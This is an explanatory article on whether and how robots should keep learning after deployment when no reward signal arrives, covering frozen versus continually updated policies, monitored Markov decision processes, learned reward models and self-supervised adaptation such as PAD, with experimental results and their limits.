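# Safe continual learning in deployed robots that receive no reward signal

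## What it means for a robot to keep learning after deployment

In robotics, continual learning is learning that continues, with no planned end, while a robot does its intended work. Usually, a developer instead trains the robot's control software in a simulator or laboratory, tests it, and ships a version that stays the same until the next release. A robot that keeps learning in a home, warehouse or hospital can adapt to conditions the developer didn't foresee, such as a slippery floor or a worn joint. But usually nobody there scores its attempts, so something other than a score has to guide the learning. The learning also changes the control software, so after a few weeks it is no longer exactly the version that passed the tests.

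### From training to use

A home robot with an arm and a camera might push a box against the wall or carry a cup to the sink. Its policy is the function that turns what it senses into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Changing the parameters changes how the arm moves in response to the same camera image.

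Training sets those numbers. In reinforcement learning the robot tries things out and receives a reward signal, a number that tells the learner how good the outcome of its action was. From the rewards the training program works out a loss, L, which is low when the policy does well, and it lowers the loss by gradient steps:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

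The symbol θ stands for all the parameters. The gradient ∇L gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly, so subtracting it moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size η keeps each move small. Training repeats this step many times.

Deployment is the period when a robot does its intended work outside the developer's training setting. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) trained policies in simulation to push a yellow cube to a red disc, then ran them on a real robot arm with an uncalibrated camera. The plain reinforcement-learning policy kept the same parameters throughout. It succeeded in 88% of 25 runs when the table looked roughly like the simulation, but its success rate was 60% on a patterned tablecloth, which also greatly increased the friction, and 60%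 under moving disco lights.

### Three regimes

An operator can respond to that kind of loss in three ways.

The simplest approach is to train the robot once and then freeze its parameters, so its performance gets worse as the home around it changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this approach "train-then-fix" and count the well-known game-playing systems, from backgammon to Go, as examples.

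Alternatively, the developer can freeze the policy and retrain it periodically. The robots record what happens, and the developer trains a new version at its own site, tests it, and releases it. Behdin and colleagues draw the resulting performance as a sawtooth. Performance falls until it crosses a threshold that human experts have set, retraining raises it, and then it starts to fall again.

The remaining regime is to keep updating the robot's parameters while it works in the field. In a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, Behdin and colleagues found that a frozen policy failed as friction built up, while a continual learner, which received a reward signal, maintained its performance.

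The distinction between periodic retraining and updating in the field is less sharp than the names suggest. Behdin and colleagues grant that periodic retraining is a legitimate way of learning and that the difference is what triggers it. Current robot fleets fall somewhere between the two. Several run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. *SOP* (2026) connects a fleet to a central learner that trains such a model online. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that share one policy across eight tasks, including grocery restocking. The policy improves from the robots' own runs and from human interventions, and it reached an average success rate of 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers 96 robots, which may run different versions of the policy as learning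 proceeds. For whoever is responsible for such a fleet, how often the policy is updated probably matters less than what testing is done after its parameters change and before the robot next moves.

All three systems learn from some judgement of their performance, whether a success score or a person's correction. They are good evidence that robots can improve in the field when they receive such feedback, but weak evidence about robots that receive none.

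### Why the reward disappears

A simulator stores the exact position of the cube, so a line or two of code can measure its distance to the disc and give more reward as that distance shrinks. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts this with real places without added measuring equipment, where the robot has to work out the reward from its own sensor readings.

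Laboratories use equipment to supply the missing reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) lists two common methods, placing objects on scales or attaching motion-capture markers to them. Both take money and time, and both work badly for deformable objects, granular material and food, which make up much of what a kitchen contains. Developers therefore tend to have the equipment only during training, so the policy can't be fine-tuned further in this way after deployment.

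In the home, the robot has only a camera image to judge its work by. Software has to work out whether the cup in the image stands in the sink or leans on the edge, and *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) treats this kind of scoring as a hard perception problem in its own right. The owner could do the scoring, but is often busy. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) add that sensors can fail and supervisors may never be there in the evening. They also point out that the task does not change when the supervisor leaves, because the same person, if present, would still give the same rewards. Behdin and colleagues (2026) contrast a robot vacuum in the factory, where instruments can reward every scenario, with the same vacuum in a home, where feedback is "sporadic at best".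 They limit their case for continual learning to deployments that still have a reward one can trust.

### Four cases of missing reward

"No reward" covers several situations that differ in what a robot can get out of them.

| Case | The home robot's situation | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reward present | A sensor in the sink reports every cup that arrives | Which actions accomplish the task, by trial and error |
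| Reward real but only sometimes observed | The owner says yes or no when at home | The task where feedback arrives, and a guess about everywhere else |
| No reward, but a proxy objective | The robot predicts which motor command led from one image to the next | Whatever improves the prediction, which helps the task only as far as the two go together |
| No objective, only stored experience | Months of images and motor commands on a disk | What tends to follow from which action, but not which results people want |

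A proxy objective is a quantity the robot can compute for itself and optimise in place of the missing reward. It often comes from self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict one part of the recorded data from another, so no human has to label anything. It can also be a form of curiosity. *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Parisi and Kanan, 2019) describes systems that treat their own learning progress as a reward. Reward-free experience consists of recorded observations and actions with no score attached. A developer can use it to train a world model, which predicts what the robot will observe after an action, but someone still has to specify which predicted outcomes are good.

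People often confuse sparse rewards with unobserved ones. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains that a sparse reward is always visible but uninformative most of the time. A robot that gets one point at the end of a ten-minute job sees zeros until then, and those zeros are its actual rewards. When a reward is unobserved, the robot receives no number at all.

Treating a missing reward as zero can harm learning. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) simulates a plant-watering robot on a ten-by-ten grid with eight plants. The robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. At any step it could ask to see its reward, but lost 0.2 points for asking. The version that treated every unseen reward as zero ended up asking all the time. The version that trained a reward model, a network that estimates the reward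 from the situation and the action, soon stopped asking and watered well.

Their framework adds a "monitor" to the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step, the monitor either shows the robot the true reward or hides it. If some rewards stay hidden forever, the robot can never be certain that its policy is the best one. Researchers call the problem "hopeless" if all rewards stay hidden, because any policy could then be optimal. Kazemipour and colleagues propose assuming the worst about whatever the robot can never observe. In their example, an agent takes a path to gold bars and rules out another path that might hold a snake or a more valuable treasure, because it will never find out which.

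Hansen and colleagues improved a robot arm's performance during deployment without any reward. The part of the arm's network that chooses actions had already learned a pushing task from rewards in simulation, and it stayed fixed. Only the part that processes images and a small prediction module attached to it kept changing. Because the arm had learned its task from rewards before deployment, this result is compatible with Behdin and colleagues' claim that "when reward is absent entirely, there is nothing to learn from." A proxy objective, such as the prediction module's, can help a robot perform an old task in new surroundings, but there is no reason to expect it to teach the robot a new task.

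Products sold as learning on the job are not necessarily cases of reward-free learning. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) reports the claims of a company founded by former leaders of Google DeepMind's Applied Robotics team. The company says workers show the robot a task, watch it try, and correct it on the spot. Its robots tend 3D printers overnight at a made-to-order plastics business, and three of them take apart used hard drives in a recycling cell. If the description is right, the robots learn from a person's corrections, which are richer than a score but available only while someone is there to give them, which is presumably not the case overnight.

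### Changed parameters and added memory

It is unclear from the company's claim what a correction changes inside the robot. Suppose the owner tells the home robot that cups go in the left cupboard. The robot can store that sentence and feed it to the policy along with the camera image, which changes its behaviour without changing any parameters. Or it can take gradient steps until the network produces the left-cupboard movement without needing the stored sentence. Test-time training takes the second approach, updating some of a model's parameters during use from the unlabelled data the model receives. Hansen and colleagues took one gradient step at each time step while the arm was working.

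Behdin and colleagues accept that adding to a model's context can in principle count as continual learning, but they consider it an open question whether a finite context can support exploration and identify which earlier action deserves credit for a result. For an operator, adding to the context differs most from updating the parameters when something goes wrong. The operator can undo a context addition by deleting the stored sentence, because the network itself never changed. A gradient step changes many parameters at once, so the dependable way to undo it is to restore a saved copy. Freezing the parameters still doesn't guarantee that the robot will behave as it did in testing, because the tests ran without the new sentence in the input.

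### When the best agents never stop learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a reinforcement learning problem continual if "the best agents never stop learning". To make this precise, they fix a set of behaviours, such as every possible setting of one network's parameters, and a learning rule that switches between them, such as gradient descent. An agent either eventually settles on one behaviour or keeps switching forever, and the problem is continual when all of the best-performing agents keep switching.

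Abel and colleagues use the example of a small grid world with ten hidden variants, each with its own walls and rewarding squares. The variant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing at every step, and the agent isn't told when it does. A learner with a constant step size collected more reward than one whose step size shrank to zero, averaged over 250 runs. The result is unsurprising, as they say, because a learner that stops updating keeps its old habits when the variant changes.

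Under this definition, whether a problem is continual depends on the set of behaviours one starts from, so the same home might be a continual problem for a small network but not for a larger one that can already cope with everything the home presents. The definition also ranks agents by reward. It requires a reward to exist, however it is implemented, but a robot in a kitchen may never observe it. Even if the best possible agent would keep learning, a robot that receives no reward may not improve by doing so, and whether it should learn at all is a separate decision.

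### Two safety questions

A robot that keeps learning without rewards needs some other guide to what it should do, and that guide can be wrong. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested a watering robot that could observe rewards only in the left half of a room. With ordinary plants on both sides, its reward model carried over to the right half and it watered properly everywhere, although the problem is formally unsolvable. They then put cacti in the right half, where watering one carried a one-point penalty that the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though its input marked them as different. In both cases the robot extended what it had learned to places without feedback, and it could not tell from its own data whether doing so was right. The experiment used a grid of a hundred squares, which is far simpler than a home, but homes also contain many objects for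 which a usually helpful action is harmful. Curiosity carries a similar risk, because a robot that rewards itself for learning progress may be rewarded as much for dropping a glass as for closing a drawer.

The other question is how much earlier test results still show once the policy has changed, since they apply only to the parameters that were tested. Behaviour drift is a robot's gradual movement away from the behaviour that engineers tested and approved. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a network loses earlier skills as it trains on new data. An operator can store the last fully tested version as a reference policy, to compare with later versions and to use as a fallback. A candidate update is a changed copy that does not yet control the robot, and rollback means returning the robot to an earlier stored version.

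A policy's performance can change greatly if it keeps learning after deployment, as one of Hansen and colleagues' comparisons in a maze game shows. A policy trained with motor-command prediction as a side task averaged 585 in its training maze when its parameters were fixed, but −416 in the same maze when the prediction task kept updating it during play. A policy whose side task was guessing how far an image had been rotated went from 729 to 681. Both policies did well when frozen, so testing them in that state would not have shown which one was safe to leave learning.

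## Deciding whether a deployed robot should keep learning

An operator who lets a robot keep learning can no longer be sure that the policy it is running is the one that passed its tests. Behdin and colleagues think continued learning is worth this loss when two conditions hold. The world must be too complicated for the agent to reach the best possible policy with its network, data and computing time, and a reward must keep arriving after release, which they call "measurable deployment". The second condition excludes robots that receive no reward, but their account of how the world changes after release applies to any robot.

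### Four sources of change

Behdin and colleagues distinguish four sources of change for a deployed robot. First, the robot alters its surroundings by working in them. If it always puts clean mugs at the front of the shelf, the household uses those and never reaches the ones behind, so the robot's own habit partly determines how the shelf is arranged next month. Second, the surroundings change for outside reasons, such as the seasons or the ageing of the robot's motors. Third, the owner's goals can change even when the kitchen doesn't, for example when a toddler arrives and knives may no longer go in the bottom drawer. Fourth, the robot eventually meets situations that no finite training phase covered.

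Continual learning doesn't help equally with wear, lighting changes, new goals and novelty. Wear and lighting changes affect the robot's sensor readings, so a learner can follow them. A new goal doesn't show up in those readings until somebody communicates it. Behdin and colleagues count "black swan" events as novelty. These are rare, very harmful events that an agent may wrongly treat as impossible. A robot that learns from experience can learn about such an event, for example a pan fire, only after one has happened.

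They also rate how strongly each source appears in their case studies. For robots that move from a simulator to real hardware, they rate changing dynamics as the main source, novelty as clearly present, and the robot's own actions and shifting goals as less prominent. If that is right, the main problem for these robots is also the one that sensor data can help with most.

### The rusting pendulum

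Their experiment uses a simulated rod, hinged at one end, that a motor has to swing up and hold upright. The hinge rusts. At each step the rod's angular velocity changes as follows:

$$\frac{\dot\varphi_{t+1} - \dot\varphi_t}{\Delta t} = G_t + k A_t - b_t\,\dot\varphi_t$$

Here φ is the rod's angle away from upright, the dot marks its rate of change and Δt is the length of a step. G stands for the pull of gravity, which depends on how far the rod leans to the side, A for the motor's torque, and k for a constant that depends on the rod's mass and length. Rust enters through b, which slows any movement in proportion to its speed. Behdin and colleagues made b grow roughly with the square of time, plus some random noise. The reward at each step was

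$$r_{t+1} = -\left(\varphi_t^2 + 0.1\,\dot\varphi_t^2 + 0.001\,A_t^2\right)$$

which comes closest to zero when the rod stands upright and still and the motor barely works.

The learner chose among seven levels of torque and updated its policy throughout each 250,000-step run, with no restarts. Every 30,000 steps, the experimenters saved a copy of the policy and ran it without further updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies did as well as the learner once it had converged. On the rusting pendulum, they got worse because a policy learned at low friction didn't push hard enough once friction rose. The learner stayed close to the best achievable performance. The pattern held across 30 independent runs. The results appear only as curves, with no number for the size of the gap.

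The ordinary pendulum is a useful control because it rules out the possibility that the frozen copies were simply poor policies. But the experiment used only one interval between copies and one pattern of rusting. Behdin and colleagues attribute the gap to dynamics that shifted faster than the copies allowed for, so more frequent copies would presumably have narrowed it.

The pendulum's reward is also unusually dependable, because software can compute it from the angle, speed and torque, and rust doesn't affect those readings. A real arm can check its basic movements in a similar way, by comparing the joint angle it commanded with the angle its sensor reports, but it has no similar check for whether a cup stands safely in the sink. The pendulum can also fall over without breaking anything.

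### Lyft and Cursor

Behdin and colleagues cite two companies' own figures as evidence from outside the laboratory. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Its acceptance rate rose by 28% while it made 21% fewer suggestions. In 2021, Lyft began using the results of matches, as they came in, to update how it pairs drivers with riders, and it credits the system with more than $30 million in additional yearly revenue. Before the global rollout, Lyft's engineers compared policies by alternating between them in live service, and they conceded that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

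Both are software systems with a measured reward, and their mistakes do little harm. A programmer dismisses a bad suggestion in a second, and a poor match makes somebody wait a few minutes. An operator can learn little from either case about a machine that can scald someone.

Cursor's system is also a slightly odd example of continual learning, because it looks like very frequent retraining. The company releases a model, collects data on it and releases the next one, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The programmer's own computer doesn't need to change the model. This suggests that machines can keep up with a changing world without each one modifying itself.

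### The case for a frozen policy

Developers can test a frozen policy at length, list the ways it fails and state the limits within which it works, and those findings hold as long as nobody changes the policy. Behdin and colleagues raise this objection to continual learning and reply that fixed policies "are not a viably safer alternative". They argue that because the world keeps changing, a frozen policy either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. They give the example of an industrial arm that repeats one task all day, yet its joints wear and its accuracy drifts.

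The reply is right that a test result can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. A grip that passes a test with new rubber fingertips may fail once they wear down. The arm therefore needs updates, or at least new tests, but the updates don't have to happen on the arm, unsupervised, while it works. A technician can measure the arm's accuracy at each service, and the developer can retrain the policy and test it before the arm moves again. Human intervention has its own risks, such as a missed service or a badly chosen test, but these are familiar and the operator can plan for them.

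Failures are also easier to diagnose when the policy is frozen. If the robot's performance drops, the cause must be in the hardware or the surroundings, because the policy hasn't changed. If the robot is still learning, the engineer also has to check whether the learning caused the drop.

Behdin and colleagues also argue against leaving the decision to people because periodic retraining limits the timing and direction of each update to what human experts know, while an agent that triggers its own updates can find a better time. They say this matters in domains that people understand poorly, such as exploring other planets, or where performance has no ceiling, as in stock trading. Neither condition applies in a kitchen, where people know a great deal about where cups go and an owner mostly wants the robot to be reliably good enough. In a footnote, Behdin and colleagues allow a designer to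 treat an agent as having stopped learning if it stays close to one policy, and they note that real deployments have acceptable ranges of competent performance. An operator who only needs to stay within such a range has much less reason to want a robot that keeps changing its policy.

Their practical advice is more cautious than their thesis. They recommend monitoring performance and safety constraints online, and keeping fallback policies ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. They also recommend treating saved models "as evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which is hard to reconcile with keeping fallbacks, because an operator can fall back only to a version that somebody has kept and identified. They add that continual learning could help a system adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch. But a robot can't discover a regulation through physical interaction,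 so someone has to turn the rule into a reward or a constraint and then check that the robot obeys it.

### What is left when no reward arrives

Behdin and colleagues recommend continual learning if evaluative signals keep arriving after release, performance degrades without intervention, and periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If a home robot's owner never scores it, its performance probably does degrade, and retraining may well be slow. But the robot receives no evaluative signal, so their recommendation does not cover it.

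Their remark that without reward "there is nothing to learn from" is still too strong if taken literally. To bring a cup to the sink, a policy has to recognise the cup, move the arm so that the cup ends up where intended, and aim for the right place. Unscored recordings help with the first two, because they show what cups look like under the new lamp and how far the arm moves for a given motor command. A self-supervised learner can use them to restore a skill the robot already had, as happened with the robot arm that kept adapting its image processing by prediction alone.

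Learning from prediction can't give a robot a new goal or reveal that an old one has lapsed. Suppose the owner decides on Tuesday that glasses belong on the high shelf. The recordings from Monday and Tuesday could be identical, so nothing computed from them can reveal the decision. Continued learning might make things worse by keeping the robot good at something the owner no longer wants.

### Rewards that exist but go unseen

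Many robots fall between a trusted reward and none at all, because the owner is home some of the time. The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the reward and the chances of each next state. A Monitored Markov decision process adds the monitor, which shows or hides that reward. As Mohammedalamen and Bowling define it, the agent's goal is to maximise

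$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}\left(r^{E}_t + r^{M}_t\right)\right]$$

where the environment reward r^E measures how well the task went, the monitor reward r^M covers things like the cost of asking for feedback, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent doesn't see r^E directly. It sees either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that no reward is visible. The sum runs over the true rewards all the same, which is the formal version of the point Kazemipour and colleagues make about the absent supervisor.

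An example shows why the handling of ⊥ matters. A robot can carry tea slowly, which is worth +1, or fast, which spills tea on the rug and is worth −2. When the owner is home, the robot can ask for a verdict, but the interruption is worth −0.2. When the owner is out, the robot sees ⊥ whatever it does.

- A robot that counts ⊥ as zero values a slow trip at 0.8 if it asks and at 0 if it doesn't, so it pesters the owner for praise on every trip. With the owner out, slow and fast trips both count as zero, and spilling tea looks no worse than not spilling it.
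- A robot that discards every step without a visible reward never learns anything about trips made while the owner is out. What it does then depends on the values it happened to start with, or on whatever its network carries over from other situations.
- A robot that learns a reward model while the owner is home estimates +1 for slow and −2 for fast and applies those numbers everywhere. It carries the tea slowly and soon stops asking.

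Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that one learner in the simulated plant-watering room ended up asking for feedback whenever it watered a plant, because it discarded unseen rewards and so learned only from steps where it had asked.

A reward model of this kind provably leads to the best policy under four demanding conditions. The agent must be able to list its states and actions in a table and repeatedly visit every combination of environment and monitor state. Each action in each situation must have some chance of showing its reward, and the rewards the agent sees must be true. The ten-by-ten watering room alone has more than 10²¹ arrangements, too many for any table, so Mohammedalamen and Bowling used neural networks and gave up the guarantee. The other conditions are also hard to meet in a home. If nobody watches the robot in the garage, it never sees a reward there, and an owner who thanks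 the robot out of politeness is not reporting the true reward.

They measure the danger by dividing the reward model's mean squared error where rewards are hidden by its error where rewards are visible. When ordinary plants stood on both sides of the room, the ratio was 1.004, so the model was about as accurate on the unwatched side as on the watched one. With the cacti, the ratio exceeded two billion. The error on a cactus can't be much larger than 4, the square of the difference between +1 and −1, so a ratio that large means the model was almost perfect where rewards were visible. An operator who judged the robot by its record in the monitored half would have had no warning. The operator also can't compute the ratio in a real home, because it requires the hidden rewards.

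They also tried to make the robot cautious. They trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, expecting the models' predictions to differ for unfamiliar things. Their algorithm then repeatedly drew ten of the models and improved the policy against the five that gave it the lowest reward, or against the single lowest. With the ordinary reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about four times per episode. The cautious policies gave that kind roughly a fifth as much water and gave familiar plants somewhat more than before. This is encouraging, but a real owner might want some of the unfamiliar plants watered, and the experiment doesn't show which.

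Under this framework, an operator can check whether every kind of situation the robot will act in sometimes gets honest feedback. If so, a learned reward model can reasonably estimate the reward when feedback is missing. In situations that never get feedback, the robot effectively has no reward signal, even if people often praise it in other situations.

### Other ways to keep up

Some alternatives keep the parameters fixed during use. Before release, a developer can randomly vary friction, mass and lighting in the simulator so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions. Behdin and colleagues call such methods worthwhile complements to continual learning but not substitutes, because they help only within the range that training covered. That limit is less serious when the developer can predict the range. A manufacturer usually has some idea how stiff a joint gets over its service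 life, so it could train for that and replace the joint before it gets any stiffer. It has no similar estimate of what objects a family will leave on the floor.

Periodic retraining can handle changes that the developer failed to predict, but the updates arrive after a delay and the developer has to test each version. It suits changes that are slow compared with the release cycle. It also lets the developer pool recordings from many homes, and the people doing the retraining can make judgements that the robot cannot, such as labelling which recorded attempts went well.

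A robot can also adapt through stored context while its parameters stay frozen. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) built such a system on existing VLAs. In the version they ran on real robots, a small added module reads a memory of earlier attempts and their rewards, then adjusts the input to the part of the frozen model that produces actions. They train this module beforehand on sequences of attempts ordered from worse to better, so it learns how behaviour should change with experience. For a fruit-placing task, the sequences began with unaided attempts, which succeeded 35% of the time, and ended with attempts under almost complete human control, which succeeded 93% of the time.

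On a real arm, the base model placed the fruit correctly in 21 of 45 runs. The adapted system did so in 19 in its first episode, when it had no history, and 28 in its fourth. The change varied widely by fruit, with starfruit going from 27% to 67% and grapes at 60% in both episodes. With 15 runs per fruit, one run changes a fruit's success rate by almost seven points.

Another of their tests isolates the effect of the reward. The robot is told to put a power adapter "into the plate", but the table holds a green plate and a yellow one, and it can learn which is right only from the reward after each episode. Over 44 runs, its success rate rose after the first reward. Without the reward, the robot could not have known which plate to choose, however many attempts it remembered.

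Shi and colleagues also ran a comparison without rewards on twelve simulated tasks. RoboTTT, which compresses past observations and actions into a small set of quickly changing weights, received no signals marking the end of an episode either.

| Method | Reward after release? | Six tasks used in training | Six unseen tasks | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adaptation | No | 48.6% | 53.3% | 50.9% |
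| RoboTTT | No | 57.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| VLRLA | Yes | 66.2% | 60.6% | 63.4% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap between VLRLA and RoboTTT to the missing rewards. That is plausible for the training tasks, though about half of the gap comes from a single task, handing over a microphone. On unseen tasks, the two methods differ by two points over 768 trials each, which is about what chance alone could produce. RoboTTT still beat the base model by five points on these tasks, so experience without rewards seems to have helped. The comparison is imperfect because Shi and colleagues had to write their own version of RoboTTT, whose developers hadn't released the code. Its training data also came from policies that had improved through reward, so someone had supplied the goals earlier, as with self-supervised adaptation.

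Frozen parameters make the system easier to restore, but the robot still depends on its memory. In a simpler variant, Shi and colleagues blanked the stored history while the robot generated its actions, and success stayed near zero. An operator of such a robot could clear the memory and let it refill, but couldn't expect switching it off to restore the original policy. The memory can also transfer between runs. When they loaded the history of one run into another run of the same task, the robot started at a success rate of about 70% instead of 55%. A history full of misleading rewards would presumably transfer just as well.

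### Matching the regime to the robot

The decision should usually depend first on what learning signal is available, because without one nothing can guide an update. The next consideration is how reversible the robot's mistakes are. A robot that may drop a sponge can tolerate bad updates that would be unacceptable in one that hands out medicines, even if both see the same change in lighting. The speed of the change matters mainly when the first two considerations don't settle the decision. A fast change favours adaptation on the robot, while a slow one leaves time for retraining and testing.

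Several rows of the table can apply to the same robot. It might adapt its image processing to the evening light, wait for the next release to correct for its worn wrist, and store its owner's new wishes as instructions.

| What changes | How fast | Can errors be undone? | What signal exists | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little beyond what training covered | Slowly, if at all | Either way | Occasional test tasks | Freeze, and repeat the tests on a schedule |
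| Joints and motors wear | Over months | Usually, if someone notices early | Joint sensors and measurements at each service | Robust training for the expected wear, then periodic retraining |
| Lighting or camera position, with light and soft objects | Minutes to days | Yes | Prediction error only | On-robot adaptation of known skills, with a tested version to return to |
| Lighting or camera position, near people, hot liquids or medicines | Minutes to days | No | Prediction error only | Freeze, stop when unsure, and retrain at the developer's site |
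| The owner's wishes | At once | Often | The owner's instructions or verdicts | Context with frozen parameters |
| Unfamiliar objects or rooms | At once | Unknown in advance | None until someone responds | Freeze, ask for help, and keep the recordings for retraining |
| Conditions that shift faster than any release cycle | Hours to days | Yes | A reward that arrives regularly and can be trusted | Continual learning, with monitoring and a fallback policy |

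## Learning from prediction in place of reward

A robot that receives no reward can still learn from a proxy objective based on the motor commands and camera images it records. Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD), a method by Hansen and colleagues, uses this idea. With the same proxy objective, PAD made a real arm better at pushing a cube but made a policy for a simulated maze far worse, so an operator needs to know what distinguishes the two cases.

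### One encoder and two heads

PAD divides the policy network into two parts. An encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers, called features, and an action head turns the features into a motor command. The developer then attaches a prediction head to the same encoder. It takes the features of two consecutive images and guesses which command took the robot from one to the other, a task known as inverse dynamics. Its loss is

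$$L(\theta_s,\theta_e)=\ell\big(a_t,\;\pi_s(\pi_e(s_t),\,\pi_e(s_{t+1}))\big)$$

where s_t and s_{t+1} are the two images, π_e is the encoder with parameters θ_e, π_s is the prediction head with parameters θ_s, and a_t is the command the robot actually sent. For commands that vary smoothly, such as a joint speed, ℓ is the squared error. For a choice among a few fixed actions, ℓ penalises the head for giving the true action a low probability.

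Before release, a simulator supplies rewards, and the developer trains all three parts together to lower one combined loss:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = J + \alpha L$$

J is the reinforcement-learning loss, which depends on the encoder and the action head, and α is the weight on the prediction task. Joint training gives the encoder features that serve both the action head and the prediction head, which is the main reason to hope that a later improvement in prediction will also help the action head.

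After release there is no reward, so nobody can compute J, but the robot can still compute L. At each time step it does the following:

1. It takes a new image and computes L for the command that led to it.
2. It takes one gradient step on L, which changes the encoder and the prediction head.
3. It passes the image through the updated encoder and the unchanged action head, and carries out the resulting command.

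Each update uses only the latest images, which the software crops at random into a batch of 32 slightly different copies. The software resets the parameters to their released values at the start of every episode. A robot in a home has no natural episodes, so its operator would have to decide when to reset the parameters.

### Why the robot predicts its command

Hansen and colleagues had two reasons for not using forward prediction, which means predicting the next image from the current image and the command. Predicting every pixel of the next image is extremely hard because so much of the image is uncertain. Predicting only its features is easier, but the encoder produces those features itself, so it can make them perfectly predictable, and the loss zero, by outputting the same constant for every image, such as all zeros. The features would then contain no information about the scene.

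An encoder trained on inverse dynamics cannot reach zero error by producing constant features, because the target, the command, comes from outside the encoder. With constant features, the prediction head can do no better than always guess the average command, and its squared error then equals the variance of the commands.

World models that combine inverse dynamics with forward prediction in feature space can still collapse. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) tested such models on a simulated reaching task, and two of three training runs collapsed. When several commands lead to similar-looking results, collapse adds little error on the inverse task, while smaller features still reduce the forward prediction error. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), by contrast, identifies inverse dynamics as sufficient to prevent collapse in models of this kind. It also cites a theorem that rules out harmful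 collapse, but the theorem requires a world without randomness and a loss of exactly zero on both tasks, and a robot in a kitchen can't count on either condition.

PAD doesn't use forward prediction, so it has no loss term that falls when features shrink. But its training signal depends on the robot sending varied commands. If an arm holds a tray still for ten minutes, a head that predicts the same command every time is almost always right, and the encoder learns almost nothing.

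### Where prediction helped

Hansen and colleagues compared the adapting policy with the same trained network held fixed. Adaptation did better in 31 of 36 test environments and lost little or nothing in the other five. In three of those five, all versions of a task in which a cart balances or swings up a pole, adaptation lowered the score by 4 or 5 points out of several hundred. In the fourth, a reaching test, both policies succeeded every time. In the fifth, a simulated arm on a moved mount, success fell from 86% to 84% with adaptation.

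The real arm, a Kinova Gen3, did 25 runs in each setting. Adaptation raised success at pushing the cube on the patterned tablecloth from 64% to 88%, or six more successful runs. Under the moving disco lights, success rose from 72% to 84%, a difference of three runs that could easily be due to chance. For the simpler task of reaching a red disc on the tablecloth, adaptation raised success from 56% to 80%, but a policy trained on randomly varied colours also succeeded in 80% of runs without adapting.

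In simulation, a two-legged walker earned an average return of 911 in its training environment. (The return is the total reward over an episode, which the experimenters compute but the adapting policy doesn't receive.) With random new colours, the return fell to 406, and adaptation raised it to 468, recovering about an eighth of the loss. Training on varied colours gave 594. When the background was a moving video instead, adaptation did better, reaching 717 against 655 for the colour-trained policy. The developers had prepared that policy for new colours but not for video, so adaptation seems most useful for changes the developer didn't foresee.

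Much of the benefit comes from letting the updates accumulate. A variant that discarded each update after a single time step beat the frozen policy on five of nine recoloured tasks, while the version that accumulated updates beat it on all nine.

Accumulation also lets a policy drift. Hansen and colleagues say they "do not explicitly prevent the embedding from drifting away from the RL task", where the embedding is the encoder's output. They tested for drift by running seven tasks for ten times the normal episode length. Adaptation still helped in six of them, and for the walker the advantage grew, with a return of 5,505 against 3,830 for the frozen policy. In the seventh, balancing a pole, the return was about 1% lower. They attribute these results to the robot continuing with a task it had already learned alongside the rewarded one, rather than learning a new task. That is plausible, and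 the results are somewhat reassuring, but ten episodes is a short time for a robot that will work for months.

Updating may also slightly reduce performance when the environment hasn't changed. In their own training environments, all nine adapting policies scored slightly lower than their frozen copies, by between 1 and 25 points. Hansen and colleagues reasonably call the performance virtually unchanged, since each drop is small compared with the variation between training runs, but the consistency of the drops suggests a real effect.

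### Where prediction did harm

In the maze, a three-dimensional game, the policy has to find green columns and avoid lanterns, and it loses a little reward as time passes. Hansen and colleagues changed the lighting or the texture of the walls, floor or ceiling. They trained one set of policies with inverse dynamics as the side task and another with rotation prediction, in which software rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle.

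| What changed | Inverse dynamics, frozen | Inverse dynamics, adapting | Rotation, frozen | Rotation, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
| Floor | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
| Ceiling | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| Lights | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

A random player scores about −870. In the maze with a new ceiling, a policy that had been collecting columns lost more than half of its advantage over random play after adapting on inverse dynamics. Adapting on rotation prediction improved the score in all four mazes. The averages come from ten training runs and are noisy, so the smaller gaps may not be real, but the drops from inverse dynamics with a new floor, ceiling or lights are too large to dismiss.

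The count of 31 improvements includes these four mazes with rotation prediction. If Hansen and colleagues had used inverse dynamics throughout, the count would have been 27 of 36. They chose the side task for each domain themselves and leave automating that choice to future work.

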